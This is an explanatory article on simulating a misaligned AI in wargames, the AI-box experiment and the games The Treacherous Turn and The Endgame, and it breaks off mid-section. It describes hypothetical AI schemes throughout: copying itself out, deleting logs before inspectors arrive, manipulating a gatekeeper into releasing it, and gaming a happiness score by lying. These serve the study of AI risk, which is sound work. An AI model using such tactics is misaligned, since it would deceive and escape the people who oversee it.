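# Role-playing a misaligned AI in wargames and tabletop exercises

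## What it means to play an adversary, and why an AI adversary is different

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences of each other's moves. The Prussian army adopted the method in the 1820s, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), and armed forces have since used it to train officers and find weak points in plans. More recently, researchers, policy institutes and governments have run wargames about crises that artificial intelligence might cause. Some of these games include a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some also include a rogue lab, a developer that hides risks, breaks commitments or deploys a system it has reason to think unsafe. Designers of games with a misaligned AI have to decide who or what chooses its moves.

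NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as an exercise in which players make decisions, meet resistance, and then have to respond to the consequences of their decisions. Wargamers call this resistance friction. It can come from a live opponent, but also from scarce resources, poor information or a prepared event that the organisers introduce during play.

A tabletop exercise is looser than a wargame: participants take roles and talk through their responses as a scenario unfolds, usually with someone to guide the discussion. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members in an AI-enabled crisis. People use the two names loosely. An editor of the EA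 Forum's *Tabletop exercises* page thought them roughly synonymous and preferred "tabletop exercise" because "wargaming" sounded militaristic. But the UK Ministry of Defence does not count a structured discussion as a game if nobody plays against the participants and no decision changes what happens later.

To see how a turn works, suppose a game has a government team, an AI company and an AI player, the participant who decides what the AI does. The game master (also called the facilitator or adjudicator) runs the game and rules on whether moves succeed.

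- **Briefing.** The game master announces that it is March, that the company's newest model is running in three data centres, and that engineers have noticed odd network traffic. A private note tells the AI player that the traffic is the model's own attempt to copy itself to a rented server.
- **Move.** The government team orders an inspection. The company, afraid of a rival, keeps the model running. The AI player writes that the model will delete the logs before the inspectors arrive.
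- **Ruling.** The game master decides whether the deletion works. Under free adjudication that is a matter of professional judgement; under rigid adjudication the rules supply the answer. Many game masters do something in between, such as setting the chance at 60 per cent and rolling dice.
- **Consequence.** If the deletion works, the inspectors find nothing. If it fails, the government team starts the next turn with evidence in hand. The clock then jumps to June, and everyone plays on from there.

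### What a red cell works from

A red cell is a person or team assigned to think and act as the adversary. (In British military usage, a red team instead challenges its own side's plans and assumptions, and need not impersonate anyone.) The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends a small cell, in a separate room if possible, so that its members don't know what the friendly side intends. They need to know the adversary's politics, economy, society, armed forces, laws and geography. They use this knowledge to describe the adversary's conditions, beliefs, motives and values, then infer its attitude to the issue at hand and predict its behaviour from that attitude. In the handbook's example, the issue is whether an adversary will sign a peace agreement. Its economic crisis and desire for stability make signing more likely, while its combative temper and belief that the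 mediators are self-serving make it less likely.

In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) draws on five years in which he played in twelve US military wargames and commanded the enemy side, Red, in nine of them. He based his play on the adversary's doctrine, the intelligence record, and how its forces had behaved in regional operations and in training, with support from experts at military and civilian intelligence agencies. He also had the advantage of practice, because Red players fight the same imaginary war repeatedly, while many players on the friendly side, Blue, are fighting it for the first time.

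All this knowledge is meant to prevent mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that an adversary shares one's own reasoning and values. The UK Ministry of Defence illustrates it with Pearl Harbor. American decision-makers knew from intelligence that Japan's leaders thought attacking the United States was risky and doubted that Japan could win a long war. The Americans concluded that Japan would not attack, because they judged those facts by their own attitude to risk. If a red cell makes this mistake, Blue ends up playing against a copy of itself. The usual remedy is to include someone who knows the adversary well enough to object.

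### Millennium Challenge 2002

But good red play is not enough if the person making the rulings will not let it count. The standard example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation. It involved over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The command wanted to test a concept it called rapid decisive operations in a fictional war set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the Red commander.

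Van Riper's own account is *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). The Pentagon did not release it until 2024, and then only in part, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it. It gives only his side, and he had a grievance when he wrote it about a week after the events, but it quotes the controllers' messages at length.

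Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept anything he transmitted, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal to aircraft with lights. Blue gave him a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. He expected Blue to attack at the deadline, so he decided to strike first, with a coordinated air, sea and missile assault on the fleet in the Gulf. An expert who assessed the results counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. By Van Riper's account, they had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

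From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Red's commander and sent instructions to Red's forces. Red units were to switch on their air-defence radars and take the expected strikes. If that failed to clear a path for Blue, the controllers would turn off the remaining defences. Later the controllers scripted the surrender of Red troops on two of four disputed islands, because Blue could not assemble enough force to take all four. They also scripted the death of Van Riper's character for a date fixed in advance.

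The organisers did this because real troops and aircraft were moving to a timetable, and the simulation had to keep pace with them. That may be an acceptable compromise for training, but it ruins the exercise as a test of a warfighting concept. Van Riper concluded that nobody could credibly present the event as more than a training exercise. U.S. Joint Forces Command nevertheless called it "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

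Two of the disputes were about what kind of adversary Red was. Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused, saying this did not fit the character's "persona" or "mind set". Van Riper replied that he was using the persona developed for the exercise, which plainly included a readiness to use chemical weapons in that situation. In the second dispute, the staff who scripted Blue's intelligence assumed that once Blue had destroyed parts of Red's network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They gave up the assumption only after detailed briefings on the couriers. Van Riper called this mirror-imaging, and it came from the adjudication rather than from a red player. The UK Ministry of Defence warns of adjudicators who become a "dominant player", as happened here when they took over Red's side.

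### What changes when the adversary is an AI

Most of Sullivan's materials have no counterpart for a misaligned AI, which has no published doctrine, past campaigns or exiles to consult. Researchers can study how existing AI systems misbehave, but that record is short and comes from systems weaker than those in many scenarios. A later system, trained differently, may not behave like existing ones.

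An AI adversary's goals are also unknown, so the British scheme of conditions, beliefs, motives and values only partly applies. A player can still ask about conditions, such as how much computing power the AI has, which networks it can reach and who can switch it off. But the UK Ministry of Defence bases its account of motives on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which runs from food and safety up to esteem and self-actualisation, and its account of values on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. An AI trained on human writing might have acquired something similar, or it might want something that no person has ever wanted. Designers therefore have to supply the goals themselves, and some choose them at random. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Adler recalls that his first instruction as the AI player was to roll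 dice to determine what the AI wanted.

Mirror-imaging is harder to catch when the adversary is an AI. Van Riper could brief the controllers about couriers and point to a persona based on knowledge of a real kind of enemy. A game master who thinks the person playing the AI is acting too much like a resentful employee or a film villain has little more than their own intuition to set against the player's.

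Playing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is also difficult because the player can't match its abilities. Adler concedes that all his plans were probably worse than those such an AI could devise. The game master is similarly limited, and has to judge whether a plan would work when neither of them could carry it out. People disagree about whether anyone can play such an AI credibly.

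A developer can also run thousands of copies of one model at once, so an AI adversary may be negotiating with a minister, writing code for its own successor and probing a power company in the same minute. A single player who submits two or three orders a turn cannot convey that. Human commanders delegate too. Van Riper wanted his forces "in command and out of control", acting on an understanding that came from long association between officers. Copies of one model might have that understanding from the start, or they might work at cross purposes once they had different tasks and information. Game designers who use one AI player have usually assumed that the copies share an understanding, without arguing for it.

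### Four ways to represent the AI

Designers have tried four solutions, and some games combine them.

A human player can improvise, bargain, lie and explain afterwards what the AI was trying to do. But the AI can be no more cunning than the player, and its character may come more from the player than from any theory of AI.

A language model can take the part instead. The designers give it a persona, the character it is instructed to play, and tell it the state of the game each turn. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) tested an AI-powered Russian red cell against NATO defence attachés, on the grounds that human experts are costly, hard to scale and limited by their own biases. When the adversary is a misaligned AI, a language model has the further advantage of at least being a machine. But a model told to act misaligned is still playing a part, as a person would be, and may draw it from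 the fiction and speculation about AI in its training data. Some wargamers would object on principle to using a model as a player. NATO Allied Command Transformation insists that human players make the decisions, while League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, want the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker. A game in which people face a language model meets either standard, because people still make decisions in it.

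A scripted adversary does what the designers wrote in advance, whatever the players do. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks), participants play the senior officials who advise the US president and respond to a written scenario. Every group meets the same crisis, which makes the groups easier to compare. No one has to imitate an alien intelligence, but the players also have no opponent trying to outwit them. When they do something the designers did not foresee, the game master has to decide what the AI does next and is then effectively playing the AI.

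The rules can also represent the AI. Its capability might rise by one step each turn, or a card might state that it has escaped, and a dice roll might determine whether the players notice. This lets the AI succeed at things that nobody at the table could plan. But the rules also reflect the designers' beliefs about AI, which players may mistake for findings.

### What a game can show

Games are good at revealing possibilities. If the AI player finds a move that the government team cannot answer, planners can work on a response even if the move is unlikely. Games also expose gaps, such as when two agencies discover that each expected the other to order a shutdown. Finally, they show how players reason. Contributors to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, argue that the value of a game played once or twice lies largely in how and why the players made their decisions, which makes the discussion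 afterwards important.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a wargame can illustrate that an outcome is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable, and people can draw false lessons from a single run. If an AI takes over in three games out of four, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the takeover rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, even assuming the games are independent trials of the same process. That interval would apply only to this game, with these rules and this kind of player. The rules may also build in part of the result. If dice give the AI a hostile goal half the time, about half the games will have a hostile AI, however likely one is in reality.

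The UK Ministry of Defence cites research in which role-play forecast the decisions of parties to real conflicts better than a single expert or game theory did. But those conflicts were between people, so the role-players had the same sort of mind as the people they portrayed.

Running a game many times does not correct for bias in the model playing it. League and Dawson had language models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. In two versions of the game, the players chose their own aims and found a way out of the crisis. In a third, the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne had earlier found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. League and Dawson's set-up differed from his in at least two ways, the absence of assigned goals and the freedom to write any move, and with only a few runs of each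 version they could not say which one mattered. More runs alone would not have settled the question. They compare running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong reading. Detecting such a bias requires something outside the model to compare it with, and no such comparison exists for an AI more capable than any yet built.

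## The AI-box experiment: one person plays a confined AI

In March 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI more capable than people, played a confined AI in a private online chat. The other player, Nathan Russell, was the gatekeeper, who alone could let the AI out. Yudkowsky had promised him $10 if he kept the AI confined for at least two hours. Russell let the AI out. In July Yudkowsky repeated the game with David McFadzean, with $20 at stake, and won again.

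Yudkowsky devised the game to settle an argument. People kept suggesting that developers could hold a powerful AI in a "box", meaning sealed hardware with a single communication channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. He replied that the AI would persuade someone to release it. His opponents couldn't imagine how, because a gatekeeper who has made up his mind can answer every argument with "no". So Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

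If Yudkowsky had lost, it would have proved little, since a superintelligence might succeed where he had failed. A win would show that the gatekeeper had misjudged what even an ordinary human could talk him into doing. Yudkowsky still calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### The rules

The first two games had no agreed rules apart from secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards, and later players have mostly kept to it.

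The players communicate only by text. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any other way, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate without limit within the fiction, but may not use real-world inducements such as money or threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint for a machine, even if a real AI could obviously use the machine to escape.

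The AI player also does part of the game master's job. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has supplied one, and both players treat it as real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The gatekeeper does not have to care about any of this, and makes the final decision in disputes about the protocol.

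The players reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript, deciding that they would never have fallen for that particular argument, and concluding that they were safe.

In September 2013 Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, made the rules stricter for the gatekeeper. Under Yudkowsky's protocol a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading it, or look at other websites throughout. Tuxedage banned both, required the gatekeeper to respond to the AI, and ruled that a gatekeeper who leaves early loses. A commenter on *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested* objected that the last rule rewards an AI player for being unbearable, when in reality people would shut such an AI down. Under Tuxedage's rules the AI player may also reduce the wager after the game, so the announced stake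 is a maximum.

Tuxedage's winning strategy relied on rapid argument that gave the gatekeeper little time to think, and Tuxedage acknowledged that the gatekeeper's duty to respond helped it work. But one reader of Tuxedage's report thought the rule changes only closed loopholes and made no real difference.

### The record

After the first two games, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play. He writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he accepted three more games, after checking that the gatekeepers could afford to lose the money. These gatekeepers would pay him if they gave in, whereas in 2002 he would have paid the gatekeepers for holding out. He won the first of the three games and lost the next two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He has said little about his methods, except that there was no clever trick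 and he "just did it the hard way".

Tuxedage played the AI four times in 2013 and won once. Tuxedage lost the first game, in January, to a gatekeeper called MixedNuts, and won in September against SoundLogic, who had never lost as gatekeeper. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes two more games, which Tuxedage played to find out whether the win had been luck. Both gatekeepers held out, one of them for five hours. Tuxedage also played gatekeeper once, against Fjoelsvider, and talked the AI player into conceding after 80 minutes. At the end of the update, Tuxedage claims three wins and three losses, but the games that Tuxedage describes come to two wins, one of them as gatekeeper, and three losses.

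pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, recounts a game under Tuxedage's rules with no money at stake. The gatekeeper, a regular role-playing partner, had put the AI's chance of winning at zero. He released it after two hours and 32 minutes. But pinkgothic had told him at the start that the AI would lose at two and a half hours, and he forgot to check the clock. Yudkowsky's protocol allows a game to run on for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, so the win stands on those terms. A more watchful gatekeeper could have claimed victory two minutes earlier.

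In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024), another gatekeeper who reported giving in, describes about four hours of play against a housemate called Ra, who typed from another room. Accounts by defeated AI players are scarcer. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double describes threatening to make the conversation too unpleasant to bear, getting the reply "Acknowledged", and eventually forfeiting.

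| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10, from the AI player | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20, from the AI player | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Third gatekeeper | Thousands of dollars, from the gatekeeper | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Fourth and fifth gatekeepers (two games) | Thousands of dollars, from the gatekeeper | Held out both times |
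| Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Unknown | Held out |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | AI player conceded |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 if released | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if released | Held out |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 if released | Held out |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Released |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | None | AI player forfeited |

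The AI player won six of these thirteen games, which fits the remark in *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* that the AI "seems to win about half the time". But people chose which games to write up, and a gatekeeper who simply refused for two hours has little to report. Under Datawitch's post, several readers mentioned winning as gatekeeper, and one wondered how many such wins go unreported. Tuxedage told commenters on *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that an AI win was "definitely the exception rather than the norm". The AI's true win rate is probably well below half, though nobody knows by how much.

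### Preparation in place of intelligence

The person playing the AI can't think faster than the gatekeeper during the game, but can do much of the thinking beforehand. Before playing against SoundLogic, Tuxedage researched SoundLogic's personality, ethical views and opinions about AI, partly from what other people said about him. Tuxedage brainstormed 30 to 40 possible lines of attack over a few hours, estimated how long each would take, and expected to have time for seven or eight at most. Tuxedage then selected some and ordered them so that the earlier ones would strengthen the later ones.

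During the game, Tuxedage could draw on this list while SoundLogic had to work out each answer on the spot. Tuxedage compared this to speed chess. A superintelligence might do an afternoon's planning between two messages, and the script gave the gatekeeper some sense of facing such an opponent. One commenter called the planning a good analogue for a real AI's superior intelligence.

A prepared script imitates an AI's speed fairly well, but a human still had to think of every idea in it. Scripts are also fragile. Halfway through the game with SoundLogic, Tuxedage replaced a prepared line with an improvised one, and SoundLogic said afterwards that he had been close to giving in before that. The anonymous gatekeeper had read about the scripts, and Tuxedage believed the gatekeeper had used this knowledge to deceive and misdirect him. Tuxedage noticed only near the end, after wasting much of his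 prepared material. A superintelligence would presumably have noticed sooner and made a new plan.

pinkgothic prepared more loosely, with a rough draft in which almost every argument could lead back to one main appeal, to the gatekeeper's compassion. The gatekeeper controlled the pace for two hours and most of the planned arguments never came up, but the main appeal did. Double's plan had no such fallback. It also rested on mirror-imaging: Double had assumed that everyone would react to the threat as Double would, and later listed the extent to which other minds differ from one's own among the lessons of the game.

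Scripting also depended on knowing the opponent. An AI in a well-designed box would know only what its developers had let it learn, which might not include the gatekeeper's name. Datawitch imagines the opposite case, an AI with access to every chat in which its gatekeeper had confided in a friend. Which case is more realistic depends on how the developers build the box.

### From a human player to a superintelligence

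The argument from these games is that people have talked their way out by text alone, and a superintelligence would be at least as persuasive, so it could talk its way out too. Defenders of the argument add that the human players were badly handicapped. Datawitch points out that Ra had one evening, while a real gatekeeper might face the AI every working day. Ra could also win only through a deliberate release, whereas a real AI could copy itself to another computer if it found a way. A single success is enough to refute the claim that nobody could talk their way out.

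In 2002 Yudkowsky would play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. This made his gatekeepers unrepresentative, but he wanted to test their confidence. Later gatekeepers mostly lacked it. Yudkowsky thought that the people who offered him thousands were merely curious. Before his game, SoundLogic gave an AI confined to answering questions a 30 per cent chance of beating him, and Alexei put the figure at 99 per cent. Datawitch was already certain of losing to a superintelligence. Their games show what one person can do to another, but they do not overturn a belief in boxing, because these gatekeepers didn't hold one. Tuxedage conceded this and was unsure what the games had proved.

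Gatekeepers were often impressed even when they won. Alexei thought Tuxedage would beat the average person 80 per cent of the time, and the anonymous gatekeeper said 90 per cent. Tuxedage had won one game in four as the AI. These gatekeepers had each paid $300 to play, and Tuxedage wondered whether they were rationalising the purchase.

#### Low stakes

Many critics think that gatekeepers give in because nothing bad will happen if they do. A commenter told Datawitch that someone who knows a housemate is playing the AI learns nothing about how they would act if they believed it might destroy the world. The results lean toward supporting the critics, since AI players won one of the five games with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake and five of the other eight. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted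 to see the AI player's methods.

Thirteen games are too few to show whether money made a difference. If it made none, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 18 per cent of the time. The expensive games also differed in other ways. Alexei had negotiated a rule that let him, rather than the AI player, decide the facts of the fictional world, and he had to leave as soon as the time was up.

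Money is also an odd substitute for danger. It gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the AI's arguments and remains even if the gatekeeper comes to believe that release would be best for the fictional world. A real gatekeeper with that belief might feel obliged to act on it. Real gatekeepers would have much more to fear than players do, but also more to gain. A player loses nothing by turning down an imaginary cure for cancer, whereas someone guarding a real AI might be turning down a real cure. The games can't show which of these differences matters more.

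#### One gatekeeper, no time to reflect

The rules remove precautions that any sensible developer could take. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult anyone, and if he asks for a week's delay, the week passes in a few seconds of play. pinkgothic thought that the defeated gatekeeper would do very well in real life, where he could step away, breathe and talk to other people. When SoundLogic was asked in the comments on Tuxedage's post whether he still stood by letting the AI out, he first said that he wasn't sure, and after more thought said that he did not. He said he had been in a phase of wanting to let the AI out, so a rule that made him wait a week might have kept it confined.

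Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he had no time to run them. His results therefore apply to a box guarded by one person with full authority. His opponents were defending that arrangement, but a developer who took the risk seriously could set up a safer one. A superintelligence might still persuade a whole committee, but none of the thirteen games used a committee.

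#### Secret transcripts

Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell why a gatekeeper gave in. Some have suspected that the AI player argued, out of character, that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky forbids real-world inducements and says he followed his own rules, but nobody else can check. After the SoundLogic game, MixedNuts read the log at Tuxedage's request and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules and the spirit of the experiment. A reader of Datawitch's post proposed that a trusted person routinely read the logs and report only a few facts, such as whether the gatekeeper had given in to publicise AI safety.

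Of the six wins, only pinkgothic's has a public log, and the players had to reconstruct part of it from memory. An outside reviewer accepted the result but thought the agreed backstory might have helped the AI player. The backstory made the gatekeeper the head of a project with competent engineers, which implied that they had probably built the AI well. Reactions to the log only partly support Yudkowsky's worry about publication. One reader wrote that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did if they were worried about the AI's intentions, but found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would.

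The games show that text alone can persuade some people who have resolved to refuse, at least when the danger is imaginary. They give no usable estimate of how often this would happen with a trained gatekeeper and a real danger. Several of Datawitch's readers offered to make a harder test possible. One offered to play gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, but predicted that nobody would accept. Those terms favour any AI player who expects to win more than one game in eleven.

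AIs are now rarely confined in the way Yudkowsky's opponents had in mind. Datawitch notes that OpenAI and Google gave their AIs internet access within months of launching them. Another reader replied that persuasion still matters, because a company's decision to release a model depends partly on employees who read its output and judge it safe. The reader suspected that many of these employees also think they could not be talked into a mistake.

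## The Treacherous Turn and The Endgame: rules that stand in for superhuman ability

In the AI-box experiment, the person playing the AI had to supply nearly all of its cunning. Two later games were designed to make the AI formidable in other ways. In The Treacherous Turn, a role-playing game released in 2023, the players jointly act as one misaligned AI and the game master plays the humans who oppose it. D. Scott Phoenix, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, designed The Endgame, which brought about 40 people together in Berkeley in 2026 to play governments, companies and other groups, with a team of three as the AI.

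### How The Treacherous Turn works

A "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to turn on its developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed a game about AI takeover in *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* and later mentored the project that became The Treacherous Turn. The project began at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on AI safety research, and a small independent team developed the open-source game.

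In The Treacherous Turn, the players share one character, the AI, whereas in most tabletop role-playing games, such as Dungeons & Dragons, each player controls a separate character. The rules divide the AI's expertise into "theories", including physical, agentic, epistemic and digital theory. An AI specialises in some of these and lacks others. Each player typically runs one specialisation, according to The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool*, which describes the game's companion software.

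Each specialisation has its own upgrades and insights, which the players record as the AI acquires them. The AI also has compute points, which represent processing power. In "long mode", time passes in turns, and the players spend these points on computational actions, tracking each one until it is complete.

The players brainstorm plans and write them in a shared log, along with any rules that apply. The game master decides how the humans respond and rolls dice where the rules call for it. The software keeps the game's clock and tracks background events. When the AI has carried out a plan, the players mark it in green, so the log becomes a history of what the AI has done.

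### The opening of A Game Called Reality

The introductory scenario sets the AI's goal, whereas some later exercises choose it by rolling dice. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* (2023) page, the players control an AI that was built to play games and now faces an unfamiliar one, the real world. Its job is to get the highest score it can, and the score depends on expressions of human happiness.

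The AI begins in a stage called Confinement. In the playtest version, it worked in a nursing home. It had noticed what looked like a huge game world outside but could not reach it, so it had to look for a way onto the internet.

Many of the obstacles are digital, but this AI specialises in physical, agentic and epistemic theory and has no digital theory. If a password protects the office computer, the players can't rely on expert hacking. One might propose befriending a nurse who knows the password, while another asks whether the computer is online. The missing skill encourages them to work through people, much as the AI in the AI-box experiment had to, though their AI isn't limited to persuading a single gatekeeper to release it.

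The scoring rule introduces a basic problem in AI safety. The developers wanted people to be happy, but the AI pursues something they could measure, which is expressed happiness. A resident may smile because a grandson has visited or because the AI has lied about a visit. If both smiles score the same, the AI has no reason to prefer the honest method.

This is a good first lesson, but a mild test of whether people can play an alien mind. Players already know what makes people smile, so they can plan without imagining an unfamiliar desire. The designers also made the scenario easy on purpose. It rewards risk-taking and "outlandish plans", and setbacks are meant to teach rather than punish. A group that escapes from the nursing home has therefore learned very little about how hard escape would be for a real AI.

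### Red-teaming that has to be fun

Kokotajlo (2023), in *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, recommends the game for red-teaming AI safety, by which he means thinking from the perspective of a misaligned AI. People can also use it to test their expectations about how developers will build advanced AI, what precautions they will take and how governments will regulate them. They can write a scenario that combines all three and share it for other groups to play. Kokotajlo considers scenario-writing a very underrated way to forecast and plan, worthwhile even if nobody plays the result.

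His original proposal was more ambitious. He hoped that many people would play, discover new ways for an AI to threaten humanity, and stop believing that "we can always just pull the plug". He also wanted to watch machine-learning researchers and policy experts play, because their choices might help predict how scientists, chief executives and politicians would behave in a real crisis. But in The Treacherous Turn all the players are on the AI's side, so a policy expert's moves show how that expert imagines an AI would behave, and only the game master has to decide what a politician would do.

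One reader of the release announcement said its emphasis on red-teaming rather than fun had put off an acquaintance. Kokotajlo replied that the game was "approximately 100% optimized to be fun", since nobody would benefit from a game they didn't enjoy. He said the designers had also put some thought into realism, which he believed made the game more enjoyable.

That may often be true, but the two aims can conflict. The best plan for a misaligned AI might be to behave perfectly for two years while its developers give it increasing access, but a group that has set aside an evening to play a scheming AI will probably want to scheme. A commenter on Kokotajlo's original proposal had similarly warned that role-playing games tend to favour human-like characters and entertaining stories over what is likely, especially when nobody knows what an advanced AI would do.

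The game master's incentives add to the difficulty. In Millennium Challenge 2002, the people making the rulings protected Blue from a Red commander who was doing too well. In The Treacherous Turn, the game master speaks for the humans and also rules on the AI's plans, but a good host wants the players to enjoy themselves and is tempted to let clever plans work. A group may come away with a plan that fooled a friend who knows nothing about data-centre security. The plan is worth showing to an expert, but until then it is only a suggestion. Kokotajlo argues for this kind of red-teaming in his announcement but reports no weaknesses that playtesters found.

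### The Endgame

The Endgame was a megagame, a large game in which many teams negotiate and act at once. A game designer who attended the Berkeley test describes it in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*. Teams of three represented OpenAI, the US government, investors ("Capital"), "The Public" and others. Over three rounds they made deals and announced actions, and the game master decided the results. Phoenix was about to present the game to AI executives at a conference and did not plan to run it again afterwards.

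Some playtesters could not tell whether the AI team represented a superintelligence acting for itself or people misusing powerful models whose safeguards they had disabled. If people are behind the attacks, the government can arrest them, bargain with them or cut off their access to the model. If the AI is acting for itself, there may be nobody to arrest, and the company that runs it may be the only one able to stop it. A team that doesn't know which it faces can't choose a sensible response, and an observer learns little from its choices about how people would respond to either threat. One playtester wanted the next version to leave human hackers to the Public and reserve the AI team for an AI with aims of its own.

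No faction had a budget. OpenAI could announce a new model and China could announce a cyberattack, and the only limits were the players' imagination, their sense of their roles and the game master's judgement. The playtester understood that Phoenix had kept the rules light because people had to learn them very quickly. But players couldn't tell how much they were allowed to do in one turn, or what would happen if two factions' actions conflicted.

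Making the AI superior is also hard when no faction has limits. An AI that can do ten times as much as a company stands out only if the rules limit how much a company can do. The playtester complained that the game treated every faction as the same kind of unit, taking the same kinds of action in the same amount of time. An AI that acts only as fast as a government lacks one of its main advantages. Any remaining superiority had to come from the ideas of its three players and the game master's willingness to let them succeed.

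Another participant had also played in a wargame run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They thought they had learned about as much from The Endgame, which lasted an hour and a half, as from the other game, which lasted more than six. In both, they wished they could trust the outcomes of creative strategies to be accurate, instead of depending on what the game master could decide in a hurry.

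For a second version, the playtester proposed five resources that factions would use up to take actions: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. The AI would follow different rules from everyone else, because a contest that starts on equal terms would be dull and teach people little about the real danger.

### Devices for making the AI superior

Between them, the two games and the proposals around them contain eight devices for giving the AI more ability than its players have.

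| Device | What it imitates | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Several players acting as one AI | Breadth | Quick agreement |
| Pausing the game to think | Speed | Discoveries that no player can make |
| Undoing a bad move | Insight into consequences | New ideas |
| Powers that grow during play | Breadth | The method behind each success |
| Hidden capability levels | Secrecy | Skill at deceiving people |
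| Entering the game late | Surprise | Insight, if the players are no better than the rest |
| Recruiting a stronger player | Insight | Ability beyond the best human's |
| An online crowd as the AI | Breadth and some speed | Secrecy and a single purpose |

#### Several players, one AI

A group notices more than one person does and can divide the work. In the nursing home, one player can plan a conversation with a nurse while another studies the building. But the players have to agree before the AI acts, which usually takes longer than deciding alone. They may also want different things from the game, which can make the AI seem less single-minded than if one person played it.

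Kokotajlo's original proposal included a way to play copies of the AI that cannot communicate. The game master would send some of the players to another room, and each group would act without knowing what the other was doing. Real copies might face the same problem, but the game probably makes it too hard, because two groups of friends lack the understanding that copies of one model might share.

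#### Pausing and undoing

Under the same proposal, the players could stop the game at any time, talk for as long as they wanted and question the game master about the world. A faster AI could do more in an instant. Kokotajlo's example is an AI that completes a year of research and designs a 3D-printable gun before anyone in the fictional world can react. Tuxedage had created a similar impression in the AI-box experiment by planning for hours beforehand.

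A pause gives the players more time for their own ideas, but it doesn't let them do a year of engineering. The game master has to announce that the research succeeded and decide what it produced. Pausing also suits a game in which all the players are on the AI's side. In a room of 40 people, everyone not playing the AI would have to wait.

Kokotajlo suggested representing the AI's better judgement with tokens that let players undo what they had just done. The AI would earn one each time it improved itself, and players could spend several together to go back further. In the story, an undone action would be a mistake the AI had foreseen and avoided.

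Letting the players undo a failed action improves the AI's decisions beyond what they could manage alone. They can try to bribe a guard, watch him call the police, and go back to before they approached him. But they are learning how the game master rules, so if the game master is wrong about how guards behave, the AI's plans will rely on the same mistake. If the failure came from an unlucky dice roll, undoing it gives the AI foresight about pure chance, which even a superintelligence might lack. The players also still have to think of every plan they try.

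#### Growing powers

In The Treacherous Turn, the AI gains upgrades and insights. In the playtester's plan for The Endgame, companies would earn money from each new model but risk making a dangerous one. As models improved, the AI team would become able to launch cyberattacks, persuade people, and take control of money, computing power and eventually military units. By about the sixth level, it would be almost unstoppable, perhaps even if the whole world united against it.

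A player can use a persuasion power on a general without inventing an argument that would work. But then nobody learns what the argument would be, so nobody can prepare the general to resist it. The designer has also largely decided the outcome at the sixth level in advance, though such a game could still show whether rival companies slow down before then.

#### Hidden capability

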